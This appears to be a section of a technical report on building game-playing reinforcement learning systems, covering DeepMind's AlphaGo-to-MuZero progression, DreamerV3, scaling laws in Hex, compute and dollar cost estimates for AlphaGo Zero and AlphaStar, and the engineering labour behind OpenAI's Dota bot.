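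These methods are most useful when a simulator is slow or can't be started from a chosen position. Dreamer can practise many times on the same stored experience. In one test, it had only 400,000 frames of each Atari game, about two hours of play. A variant of MuZero that searches old games again with its newest network used 200 million frames per game and reached a median score of 731%, on a scale where a random player scores 0% and a human tester 100%. The standard version used a hundred times as many frames and reached 2,041%.

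A learned model isn't worth the extra compute when the simulator is already fast. Dreamer took 7.7 days on one A100 GPU to learn an Atari game from 200 million frames. At its top speed, the Generals.io simulator produces 200 million turns in about five seconds, so learning from fewer turns would help very little. The original MuZero also assumed that a move in a given position always has the same result, which rules out games with dice or shuffled cards, and the MuZero paper did not address hidden information.

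None of these methods solves the problem of a reward that random play never finds. In Montezuma's Revenge, MuZero scored 0 in the standard test. In a separate comparison by Hafner and colleagues, Dreamer scored 1,852 and PPO scored 2,368, both about half the human reference score or less. A designer who chooses a more advanced method may still need a curriculum or human examples.

### What DeepMind removed between AlphaGo and MuZero

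Traditional game programs contain a lot of knowledge specific to one game. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played used hand-written measures of pawn structure and king safety, a book of openings, tables of solved endgames, and search shortcuts that rely on the values of the pieces. A team adapting it to a different game would have to replace most of this. DeepMind's four systems show how much of this knowledge a learning program can do without.

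AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, already learned much of its play, but it started from human games. One network learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through self-play. Another learned to predict the winner. During search, AlphaGo also used a simpler, faster policy to play positions out to the end of the game.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It started from random play and took as input only the positions of the stones, not the hand-made features used in AlphaGo. It also merged AlphaGo's two networks into one and dropped the fast playouts. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than that version after 36 hours of training and beat it 100 games to 0 after 72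 hours.

To test what human games would have contributed, the researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught system surpassed it in playing strength within a day. For Go, then, using human games would have saved less than a day of training on DeepMind's hardware.

AlphaGo Zero still relied on facts about Go. A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing who is winning, so the program turned each position into eight training examples. It also assumed every game ends in a win or a loss. An automatic procedure had tuned its search settings for Go.

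AlphaZero dropped all three. Chess is not symmetrical, since pawns move only forward and castling differs on the two sides, so AlphaZero used no symmetries. Chess also has draws, so AlphaZero predicted the average result instead of the chance of winning. It used the same network design and almost all the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network from scratch for each game. Making the program more general did not have to make it weaker, since AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 at Go.

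Silver and colleagues list what remained specific to each game:

- **The rules**, which the search uses to make moves, recognise the end of a game and score it.
- **The input encoding.** The network receives the position as a stack of grids, each marking one thing, such as the player's own knights. Go needs 17 grids, chess 119 and shogi 362, including grids for castling rights, repeated positions and captured pieces.
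- **The output encoding.** In chess, the network chooses among 4,672 combinations of a starting square and a type of movement. In shogi there are 11,259.
- **The exploration noise.** The program adds noise to the network's probabilities so that it sometimes tries unlikely moves. The setting was 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of legal moves.
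- **The maximum length of a game**, after which chess and shogi count as drawn and Go is scored as it stands.

The last two are single numbers that anyone who has watched a few games could estimate. The encodings take more work, but they can be simple. When the researchers replaced the grids of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost the same.

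AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the next position, exclude illegal moves and stop when a game was over. MuZero's search used a learned model for all three instead. The network soon stopped suggesting illegal moves because its training games contained none.

MuZero still needed a simulator for training. A program with the correct rules ran every training game, listed the legal moves in the actual position and determined the winner. MuZero also kept the encodings, and the one for chess grew from the last 8 positions to the last 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly. Moving from board games to Atari required new settings too, including 50 continuations per move instead of 800, a different way of choosing which stored positions to train on, and a different way of representing scores.

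| System | What DeepMind removed | What remained specific to the game |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, hand-made features, fast playouts | Rules, encodings, symmetries, tuned search settings |
| AlphaZero | Symmetries, most game-specific tuning | Rules, encodings, noise level, maximum game length |
| MuZero | Rules inside the search | Rules for running the games, encodings, separate settings for Atari |

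Neither the AlphaZero paper nor the MuZero paper gives line counts, so they don't show what share of the code a new game would replace. The simulators described earlier are a better guide. They can run to tens of thousands of lines, while an encoding only describes the board and the moves. In a complicated game, the rules therefore probably make up most of the game-specific code, and all of these learning methods need a program that applies the rules.

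### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

A learning program's settings may have to change even if its code stays the same. It has dozens of these settings, called hyperparameters, such as how far each update moves the weights and how strongly the policy is pushed to explore. If every new game needs its own values, somebody has to find them by running the training repeatedly.

Hafner and colleagues designed DreamerV3 to avoid this, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in 2025. A major obstacle is that rewards differ in size. One game pays 1 point for a win and another pays thousands for a single move, so a setting that balances reward against exploration in the first game fails in the second. Dreamer compresses large numbers before predicting them, using the function

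symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1),

which turns 1 into 0.7, 1,000 into 6.9 and 1,000,000 into 13.8. It also divides the policy's total rewards by their typical range when that range is large. It doesn't enlarge small rewards, because that would amplify noise in games where the policy has hardly scored yet.

The researchers tested one configuration of Dreamer on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes, simulated robots and the building game Minecraft. Each agent trained on a single A100 GPU. Dreamer matched or beat most of the specialised methods they compared it with, many of which other researchers had tuned for one group of tasks. It did not get the best result on every task. In the Atari game Alien, for example, it scored 10,977 and MuZero scored 56,835.

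In Minecraft, Dreamer was the first system to collect diamonds without human examples or a curriculum. Each run took nine days, which made extensive tuning impractical, so the researchers used the default settings. All ten agents found at least one diamond during training. An earlier system, VPT, learned from recordings of people playing and then trained on 720 GPUs for nine days.

"One configuration" still leaves some choices to the user. Hafner and colleagues used a network of 12 million parameters for the simulated robots and 200 million elsewhere. Dreamer practised on each stored step 32 to 1,024 times, depending on how much experience the test allowed for each group of tasks. These choices mostly determine how much computing is used to make up for limited experience, and a user can make them without a long search.

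The Minecraft result also depended on work outside the learning program. The researchers simplified the controls, held the jump key down long enough for the agent to jump, and fixed an error that ended many games after the agent broke the diamond ore but before it picked up the diamond. They found these problems by playing the game themselves.

The reward was also more helpful than a single point for a diamond, because it gave one point for each of 12 items, from a log to an iron pickaxe and finally the diamond. The Factorio agents described earlier failed partly because their achievements skipped a necessary step. Even with its more complete list of rewarded items, Dreamer obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of games by the end of training.

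### Generic methods in games with hidden information

Dreamer's tests did not include self-play, in which a policy trains against a copy of itself and the two can cycle through the same strategies forever. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if one policy plays mostly rock, its copy learns to play paper, and the first then learns to play scissors. Many researchers concluded that ordinary methods such as PPO were unsuitable for competitive games with hidden information, and developed specialised ones.

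Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested that belief. They measured exploitability, which is the average result that the best possible opponent would achieve against a policy. If J(π₁, π₂) is the first player's average reward when the players use policies π₁ and π₂, then

exploitability = ½ [ max J(any policy, π₂) − min J(π₁, any policy) ].

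A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins every time. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

Computing this exactly is difficult in large games, so the researchers wrote fast programs to do it for five. One was Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, and the others were versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart.

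The researchers compared three generic methods, including PPO, with four specialised ones. Two of the specialised ones train against collections of earlier policies. A third tracks how much better the alternatives to each move would have been, and the fourth, R-NaD, comes from a DeepMind system for the board game Stratego. For each method and game, they tried 50 configurations three times each, then ran the best five another ten times each so that a lucky first result would not count. This came to 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 CPU-hours.

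No specialised method outperformed the generic ones. R-NaD and one of the methods that train against earlier policies came close in some games, and the other two specialised methods were mostly uncompetitive. The three generic methods performed about equally well.

Rudolph and colleagues stress that their study doesn't settle the question. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only one or two versions of each specialised approach, and every run stopped after 10 million steps, when preliminary tests suggested all the methods were still improving. The generic methods also started from an exploration setting that earlier work had found to suit such games, while the specialised ones mostly started from the defaults in their published code. But results from larger games also support using generic methods. The Generals.io agent trained with PPO by playing against its current self, and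 Ataraxos reached superhuman play at Stratego with a related generic method.

A team with a new competitive game can therefore start with a standard learning program and plain self-play, without first building a system to store old opponents and choose among them.

### How much the details matter

The same study also shows why a generic method can still take a lot of work to apply. PPO gives the policy a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and the bonus that works best in these games is larger than is usual in single-player tasks. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that PPO got its bad reputation partly because researchers set this one number too low, so the policy explored too little.

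Finding good settings takes many runs. The study tested 50 configurations three times each, or 150 runs per method and game, before the final comparison. At the study's average of about 49 CPU-hours per run, tuning one method for one game on a three-by-three board takes about 7,400 CPU-hours. A team could use fewer runs, but each run takes far more compute for a large game.

Public versions of PPO also vary substantially in performance, according to Hafner and colleagues, who cite a catalogue of 37 PPO implementation details by Huang and colleagues (2022). Two teams that both report using PPO may therefore have used programs of quite different strength. Hafner and colleagues also note that adjusting settings for a new kind of task takes effort, citing a large experimental study by Andrychowicz and colleagues (2020).

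Some design choices have very large effects. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo's network design with AlphaGo Zero's, using identical training data. Switching to a newer type of network produced a gain in strength that corresponds to winning about 97% of games against the original design. Merging AlphaGo's two networks into one produced a further gain of about the same size.

In Generals.io, agents trained for 24 hours only on the moves with the most surprising results won roughly 70 to 81% of games against agents trained on every move. Chance also affected how well a setting performed. When Straka and colleagues ran their preferred setting five times, three runs finished above every run with other settings, but one finished low. If they had seen only the low run, they might have rejected the setting they eventually used.

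Newer methods have reduced this sensitivity without eliminating it. When Hafner and colleagues removed Dreamer's stabilising techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, average performance fell each time, but each technique was critical on only some of the tasks. This suggests that the fixed settings work because the program now makes adjustments that people used to make by hand. PPO also benefits from accumulated experience. Hafner and colleagues' version of PPO, which used the same settings for all their tasks, matched the published score of a highly tuned version on 16 games with randomly generated levels.

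Good settings may also carry over between similar tasks. In *Flying on Imagination* (2026), a study of simulated drones with a Dreamer-style model, the quality of the model depended far more on the network and training choices than on the environment. The same configuration worked across environments, so it had to be found only once. Straka and colleagues found that three different pairs of schedules for reducing the size of updates and the exploration bonus produced agents of similar strength in Generals.io, although earlier work on Stratego had described the exact schedule as critical. They ran each pair only once.

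The evidence that fixed settings work is strongest for competent play. Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer mainly with other learning systems, and Rudolph and colleagues used games small enough to analyse exactly. The Generals.io project is a more relevant precedent for superhuman play in a large game, and it used over four times as much GPU time comparing settings as on the final run. A team can reasonably start from published settings and expect to learn within a few runs whether the objective is trainable. If the system has to beat the best humans, the team should plan for several times the compute of the final run.

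## Estimating the compute before training starts

A team needs to estimate the compute for its final training run before it can budget for several times that amount. For a system that learns by playing, the team can calculate most of the estimate by multiplication.

### From network evaluations to dollars

If F is the number of FLOP the network needs to evaluate one position, then

training compute = games × moves per game × (evaluations per move × F + passes × 3F),

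where "passes" is the number of times the program trains on each stored position.

Epoch AI estimates F as roughly twice the number of connections in the network, because each connection takes one multiplication and one addition. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, F is roughly twice the number of weights. Many board-game programs use convolutional networks, which have far more connections than weights because they apply the same weights at every point of the board. For these networks, doubling the number of weights greatly underestimates F.

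The formula includes a 3 because learning from a position takes about three times as much calculation as evaluating it. The program first evaluates the position, then works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error. This second step takes about twice as much calculation as the first.

AlphaGo Zero is a good case to practise on. After the three-day run described earlier, DeepMind trained a larger network for 40 days, and it played 29 million games against itself. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, an online estimate of the bill, assumes 211 moves per game. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that the search used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move and that one pass of learning from that move used about 10¹¹ FLOP. The calculation is as follows.

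1. 29 million games × 211 moves = 6.1 billion moves.
2. 6.1 billion moves × 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP = 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP for the search.
3. 6.1 billion moves × 10¹¹ FLOP = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the updates, if the program trains on each position once.

The search accounts for more than 99% of the total. To convert the total into chip-hours, a team needs to know the chip's speed. The third version of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip designed for neural networks, has a peak of 123 trillion FLOP per second, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v3*. For networks other than large language models, Epoch AI suggests assuming 40% of the peak. At that rate, one chip performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, and the 40-day run needs 1.9 million chip-hours. At Google's 2020 price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $3.7 million.

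The 40% is the least certain number in this estimate. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and in Epoch AI's tests on single GPUs they ran at 30% to 75% of their peak speed. The same run would cost $5 million at 30% and $2 million at 75%. A cloud price also includes the provider's profit, so Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) treats it as an upper bound on the actual cost of the computing.

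Another way to estimate the cost is to add up the time the games take to play, as *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* does for the three-day run. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology (2024), that run produced 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds per move. Played one after another, the games would last 13 years. Fitting them into three days takes 1,595 machines with four TPUs each. At the 2018 price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, the total is $2,986,822.

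Counting FLOP gives a much lower cost for the same run, at most $630,000 on the newer chips. Newer hardware and lower prices explain part of the gap. The time-based method also assumes that each machine played one game at a time, but a chip works far more efficiently when it evaluates positions from many games together. An estimate based on seconds per move therefore requires knowing how many games shared a chip.

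### Why search makes self-play expensive

Learning from one position in a recorded game takes as much compute as three evaluations. If the program has to produce the position itself through self-play, and tries 1,600 continuations before each move as AlphaGo Zero did, it takes 1,603 evaluations, more than 500 times as much. With AlphaZero's 800 continuations, the ratio is about 270.

Self-play without search takes much less compute than self-play with search. A method like PPO evaluates each position once to choose a move and then learns from it, so a single pass takes as much compute as four evaluations instead of three. The simulator adds to this, but a fast one adds little, as the Generals.io project showed.

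Learning from recorded games takes little compute, but the recordings are limited in number and quality. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a video game in which players build economies and armies in real time. A network trained to copy 971,000 recorded games between good players played better than 84% of ranked humans. After reinforcement learning, AlphaStar played better than 99.8% of them. A team whose objective nobody has worked on before usually has no recordings to learn from.

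### Predicting a large game from small ones

The number of games the system will need is one input to the multiplication, and it is unknown before training. A team can estimate it from small runs if strength grows with compute in a regular way. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) tested whether strength grows this way, using AlphaZero and the board game Hex.

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules stay the same on a board of any size, so a researcher can make the game harder just by enlarging the board. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and every model tried 64 continuations per move. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had every pair from the same board size play 1,024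 games.

The results of these games determined each snapshot's Elo rating, the kind of rating that chess players have. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of games, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. Only differences between Elo ratings matter, so Jones could set the zero point anywhere and chose perfect play. This was possible because an existing program, MoHex, plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The best of the trained agents matched MoHex.

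For each board size, Jones then took the highest rating that any snapshot had reached with a given amount of compute. At first the rating stays flat, because very small runs play no better than random. Then it climbs steadily, and it levels off at perfect play. The climb closely follows

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4,400,

where C is the training compute in FLOP and n is the length of the board's side. Ten times the compute adds 510 points. One extra row and column subtracts 430, and it takes 10^(430/510), or about 7 times the compute, to win them back.

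Doubling training compute adds 510 × log₁₀(2), or about 154, Elo points. By the Elo formula, an agent with twice its opponent's training compute should therefore win about 71% of games, which Jones describes as roughly two-thirds. Jones compares this with a lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. The similarity would be consistent with training that finds strategies at a steady rate, where the player with the best strategy wins, though Jones allows that it may be a coincidence. The match is also only approximate. A player with ten times the compute would win 91% of lotteries, while the fitted line predicts that it would win 95% of Hex games.

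#### What a bigger board would cost

Setting the Elo to zero in the fitted relation and solving for C gives the compute needed for perfect play. Jones reached near-perfect play on a 9×9 board in a little under three hours on one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Multiplying by 7 for each extra row and column gives the predictions below for larger boards, which Jones did not train on.

| Board | Compute for perfect play | Time on one RTX 2080 Ti |
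|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 3 hours (measured) |
| 10×10 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 21 hours |
| 11×11 | 8.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 6 days |
| 13×13 | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 295 days |

If such a card rents for 30 cents an hour, the 11×11 run would cost about $44 and the 13×13 run about $2,100. Training a weaker agent takes less compute, with every 510 points below perfect play reducing it tenfold.

To test such predictions, Jones fitted the relation to the smaller boards alone and compared its predictions for larger boards with the actual results. The error was small and fell quickly with each board size added to the fit. There was no perfect player to compare with on boards larger than 9×9.

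An appendix gives some idea of how uncertain these estimates are. Jones also rated every snapshot by its games against a single top agent instead of against all the others. These ratings were noisier, and the fitted numbers changed from 510 and 430 to 600 and 590. Each extra row and column then multiplies the compute by 9.6 instead of 7. This raises the estimate for a 10×10 board from 21 GPU-hours to 29, and for a 13×13 board from about 7,100 to 26,000. A team can therefore put some trust in a prediction one or two board sizes beyond its largest test, but much less in one that goes further.

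The relation also describes the best of many runs, so a team that chooses the wrong network size or stops training too early will get a weaker agent for the same compute.

#### Paying during training or during play

A system can also play better by searching longer before each move. Jones tested trained agents with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move and found that ten times as much training compute can replace about fifteen times as much playing compute. For example, an agent that needed to search 150 positions per move to reach some level would need only about 10 after training with ten times as much compute. More training can't reduce the search below one position per move.

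Jones was surprised that training could so easily substitute for search. Jones's explanation is that a search during play only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position that might arise.

The right balance between training and search depends on how many games the system will play. Suppose, with invented prices, that training costs $1,000 and each game then costs 15 cents to play. Training ten times as long costs $10,000 but cuts the cost of each game to 1 cent, which saves enough to cover the extra $9,000 after about 64,000 games. A company that serves millions of players should therefore train more, while a research team that wants to win one exhibition match should search more during play.

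### Whether other games follow the same law

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that an agent's playing strength γ grows as a power of its training compute C in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five marbles and rotate a quarter of the board after each placement. They defined γ so that agent A beats agent B with probability γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B)). An Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀(γ) plus a constant, so this is the same kind of law as the one in Hex, where Jones's 510 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute mean that γ grows roughly as C^1.3.

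The exponents for Connect Four and Pentago were similar, which suggests that an estimate from one game may carry over to another. Neumann and Gros also found that the best network size for a given amount of compute follows a power law. A network that is too small stops improving early, and one that is too large uses up the available compute before it has played enough games. With this law, a team can use small runs to choose the network size for a large run.

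*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) adds checkers and Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, and reports that power laws hold in all four games "either partially or fully". Where a law holds only partially, a team that extrapolates from the range where it holds may misjudge the compute needed for a run outside that range.

These studies all used two-player board games in which both sides see everything, and most used small networks. On other kinds of task, extra compute can stop helping altogether. The Factorio agents described earlier stopped improving after about 1.5 billion steps, so a team extrapolating from the first billion would have predicted progress that didn't happen. Very short pilot runs can instead make a method look worse than it is. In Hex, agents from the smallest runs played no better than random, so someone who saw only those runs might have concluded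 that the method didn't work.

### The AlphaStar bill

For a system as large as AlphaStar, outsiders usually estimate the cost from the hardware its makers report. Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents at once. For each of StarCraft's three races, which are sides with different units and buildings, there was one main agent and three others that trained to find weaknesses. Each agent used 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days, or 1,056 hours. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied these figures by Google's price of $8 an hour to estimate what it would cost an independent researcher to repeat the run:

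12 agents × 32 TPUs × 1,056 hours × $8 = $3,244,032.

The answer depends on whether "a TPU" means a chip or a device with several chips. Agarwal and colleagues describe the 32 TPUs as chips, but the $8.00 an hour listed on Google Cloud's 2020 price page, *Cloud TPU*, is for a single third-generation device. According to Google Cloud's technical documentation, that device has eight cores and each chip has two, so the device contains four chips and each chip cost $2 an hour.

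The 32 TPUs used to train each AlphaStar agent were devices with eight cores each. For each agent, Vinyals and colleagues used 16 of these devices to choose moves and another 128 cores to update the network, for a total of 256 cores, or 32 devices. The Register (2019) reported 384 eight-core units for the whole project, which is 32 for each of 12 agents. The estimate of $3.2 million is therefore right, but the word "chips" is wrong, and taking it literally could have made an estimate too high or too low.

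| What is multiplied | Price per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 32 devices per agent | $8 per device | $3.24 million |
| 32 chips per agent | $2 per chip | $0.81 million |
| 128 chips per agent | $8 per chip | $12.98 million |

The highest of these totals is 16 times the lowest. Estimates in FLOP can go wrong in the same way. AlphaStar's training took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming 128 chips per agent running at 40% of their peak. That is close to the figure for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. Assuming 32 chips per agent instead would make the AlphaStar estimate a quarter as large.

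The $3.2 million also leaves out the ordinary processors that ran the game. Each agent played 16,000 StarCraft matches at a time, on the equivalent of 150 processors with 28 cores each. Over 44 days, the 12 agents used about 53 million core-hours. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing* gives an example of a small machine with two virtual processors at $0.095 an hour. Two virtual processors usually correspond to one physical core, so at this price running the game would have cost about $5 million, more than the TPUs.

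Vinyals and colleagues used preemptible processors, which are cheaper because the provider can take them back at any time. If the discount was 70%, as it was for Google Cloud's preemptible TPUs, the processors would add about $1.5 million. Repeating the AlphaStar run at 2020 prices would therefore cost an estimated $5 million to $8 million, depending on the discount. Much of the extra cost of the processors might have been avoided if StarCraft had run on the TPUs themselves, as Generals.io ran on GPUs.

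### Why more chips eventually stop helping

AlphaStar trained on 384 devices for 44 days. With ten times as many devices, training would probably still have taken more than four and a half days, because only part of the work can run in parallel.

Games can run in parallel, but updates to the network have to happen in order, as in the Connect Four training. Suppose training takes 100 rounds. In each round, one chip would need 10 hours to play the games, and updating and copying the weights would then take 6 minutes, no matter how many chips are used. These invented figures give the following results.

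| Chips | Wall-clock time | Chip-hours paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 hours | 1,010 |
| 10 | 110 hours | 1,100 |
| 100 | 20 hours | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 11 hours | 11,000 |

Going from one chip to ten makes training about nine times faster and costs 9% more. Going from 100 chips to 1,000 saves nine hours but costs more than five times as much. Training takes at least 10 hours, however many chips are used.

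A team can try to avoid this limit by learning from more positions in each update and making fewer updates. Each update follows an average over a batch of positions. A larger batch makes that average less noisy, so the program can safely take a bigger step. Once most of the noise has gone, doubling the batch hardly reduces the number of updates. Researchers can estimate the batch size at which this happens from a quantity called the gradient noise scale. Jones calculated a noise scale of about 32,000 positions for the largest Hex boards and used batches of that size. Typical AlphaZero programs use batches of about 1,000, so some of them may be able to use more chips.

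Another problem is that some chips play while others update the network, so the games come from a slightly outdated policy. Vinyals and colleagues sent new weights to AlphaStar's game-playing chips every 10 seconds, and in that time the updating chips processed about half a million steps of play. The researchers needed special corrections to learn from such data, and adding more game-playing chips without speeding up the updates would have made the mismatch worse. Jones kept only the 64 most recent moves from each of 32,000 parallel games and found that training became much faster, plausibly because the data was fresher.

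When many chips train one network, they also have to exchange data constantly, so each chip spends more of its time waiting. Epoch AI therefore recommends assuming that large groups of chips run at a lower share of their peak speed. Dividing the training time measured on one chip by 1,000 would underestimate the time needed on 1,000 chips.

### What the final run leaves out

Published training costs almost always refer to one successful run. Epoch AI's dollar estimates cover only the final run, and Agarwal and colleagues say that their AlphaStar figure excludes tuning and evaluation. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators leave out failed experiments when measuring a model's training compute. They reason that such experiments add more to the field's general knowledge than to the abilities of one model.

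That rule is sensible for comparing finished systems, but a team with a new objective also needs compute for experiments, and in the Generals.io project the experiments used more than the final run. Agarwal and colleagues give another example from their Atari research, where they tried 20 configurations of one method. They ran each configuration three times on each of ten games, and each run took four to five hours on one GPU. Tuning this one method therefore took 2,400 to 3,000 GPU-hours.

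Evaluation can also take a lot of compute, because a learning program gives different results each time it runs and so has to be tested over several runs. According to Agarwal and colleagues, testing a method on the standard set of more than 50 Atari games, with at least five runs per game, takes over 1,000 GPU-days. In the Hex study, Jones used about 500 GPU-hours for training and another 100 to play about 700 million evaluation games between the snapshots. The fastest run to near-perfect play on the 9×9 board took less than three GPU-hours, so the whole project used about 200 times as much compute as that run.

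Most of the Hex study's 600 GPU-hours went into measuring how the compute needed grows with board size. A team that only wanted a Hex player wouldn't need to measure this so thoroughly, but measuring first takes little compute compared with a large training run. The whole study used less than a tenth of the 7,100 GPU-hours that its fitted relation predicts for a single 13×13 run. Jones also kept most training settings the same on every board and mainly changed the network's size and the length of the run, so a team could do much of its tuning on small boards, where a failed run wastes minutes instead of months.

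## The labour of engineers and of coding agents

Research teams seldom publish dates for the work that comes before the final training run. OpenAI published them for its first bot for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. The bot played a one-against-one version, which some tournaments also use, and beat several of the world's best players in August 2017. Its timeline gives a rough idea of how much human time is left out of compute figures.

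### OpenAI's one-against-one Dota bot

The dates below come from OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) and from *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), Y Combinator's interview with Greg Brockman and Szymon Sidor of OpenAI. The ratings are Dota 2's own, and about 15% of players rate below 1,500, 58% below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2016 | OpenAI chooses the game |
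| Late December 2016 | Two people start work |
| 1 March 2017 | First result from reinforcement learning, in a simplified setting |
| 8 May | A tester rated 1,500 says he is improving faster than the bot |
| Early June | The bot beats that tester |
| 30 June | It wins most games against a tester rated 3,000 |
| 8 July | It barely gets its first win against a semi-professional rated 7,500 |
| 7 August | It beats three strong players, two of them 3–0 and the professional Pajkatt 2–1 |
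| 9 August | It beats Arteezy, a top professional, 10–0 |
| 10 August | It beats Sumail, the top one-against-one player, 6–0 |
| 11 August | It beats Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 |

OpenAI's team needed more than five months to beat a player ranked in about the bottom 15%, and then about ten more weeks to beat a former world champion. The engineers kept changing the program during the last month, which OpenAI presented as evidence of what self-play can do with enough compute. The company attributes the bot's steady rise to new input features, better algorithms and larger runs. A single training run lasted up to two weeks, and the run that produced the tournament bot began about two weeks before the event. Self-play by itself therefore accounts for a few weeks of the seven and a half months.

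The team grew from two people to about ten, so it put in less than the 75 person-months that ten people would have worked full time from the start. Sidor thought machine-learning science took perhaps a few person-weeks, and almost all the rest was engineering. For example, Dota would not start on a cloud GPU without a monitor attached, so the engineers simulated one. They also wrote code to skip most of the game's graphics calls so it could run without a GPU. The game's files took up 17 GB, but the system that distributed software to the machines accepted pieces of at most 5 GB, so Brockman wrote a program to split the files.

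In a blog post, *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, an outsider had guessed that the bot took some "grunt work" and an off-the-shelf learning algorithm. The post also pointed out that OpenAI's reported training time of two weeks is hard to interpret without the number of machines.

OpenAI also tried writing a bot by hand. Rafal Jozefowicz, whom Brockman and Sidor describe as a very good engineer, spent about three months on its fixed rules. A colleague then set up reinforcement learning and, after one or two weeks, had a bot that beat it. The comparison probably understates the labour that reinforcement learning requires, because the team had already done much of the work to connect its code to the game. Writing the rules had also taught the team how the game's interface behaved.

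People and self-play both contributed to the final week's improvement. On Monday of that week, Pajkatt won a game by buying an item called a magic wand earlier than any opponent had in training. Several engineers stayed up all night to add that purchase to the training games. They had no time for a new two-week run, so they edited the one in progress and checked every character of the change, because a bug would have ruined the run.

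On Wednesday, the engineers found that the new bot took needless damage at the start of each game. They combined it with Monday's bot, which played the opening while the new one played the rest, and finished 20 minutes before Arteezy arrived. Three more hours of self-play then corrected the fault without anyone writing a fix.

Work like this is hard to schedule. The team first set targets such as beating a certain player by a certain date, but when it missed one, nobody knew what to do next. It switched to listing the ideas it would try by the following week, because it could be sure of finishing the list. Before the tournament, the team estimated its chance of success at about 50%.

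### Why debugging takes so long

Reproducing a published result can also take one person months. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes reproducing work by OpenAI and DeepMind in which an agent learns from human feedback instead of a programmed reward. Rahtz planned three months for this side project and needed about eight. It used 442 GPU-hours and 7,700 processor core-hours of cloud computing, which cost about $850. A university cluster supplied another 1,500 hours of computing.

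Getting the code to work on a supposedly simple test task took four times as long as writing the first version.

Learning programs can fail without an error message. Rahtz's training runs failed this way for a couple of months because the program scaled rewards and image data wrongly at one stage. The network that predicted rewards looked accurate throughout, so Rahtz had no sign of the cause. Later, Rahtz corrected a different mistake and training stopped working altogether, although the network's accuracy looked unchanged.

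Each test also takes hours. An agent needed about ten hours of training to win reliably at Pong, so a programmer who starts a run in the evening and reads the result the next morning can test seven ideas a week. In most programming, trying an idea is quicker than thinking it through. Rahtz made better progress after starting to think for longer before each run, sometimes for several days.

Chance makes the results harder to interpret. Settings that Rahtz believed were sound worked in only one of three identical runs. If a correct program succeeds a third of the time, it will fail three times in a row with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%, so three failures are weak evidence of a bug. It takes eight failures to bring that probability below 5%. With ten-hour runs, testing one idea would then take more than three days, unless the programmer pays for several machines at once. *Deep Reinforcement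 Learning That Matters* also reports that randomness in the test environments and in the methods makes it hard to tell whether improvements reported across the field are real.

*Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up*, another account from the same period, describes learning the subject in about 15 hours a week over six months, or roughly 390 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that labour would cost $39,000, more than forty times Rahtz's computing bill.

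### Coding agents build a Connect Four player

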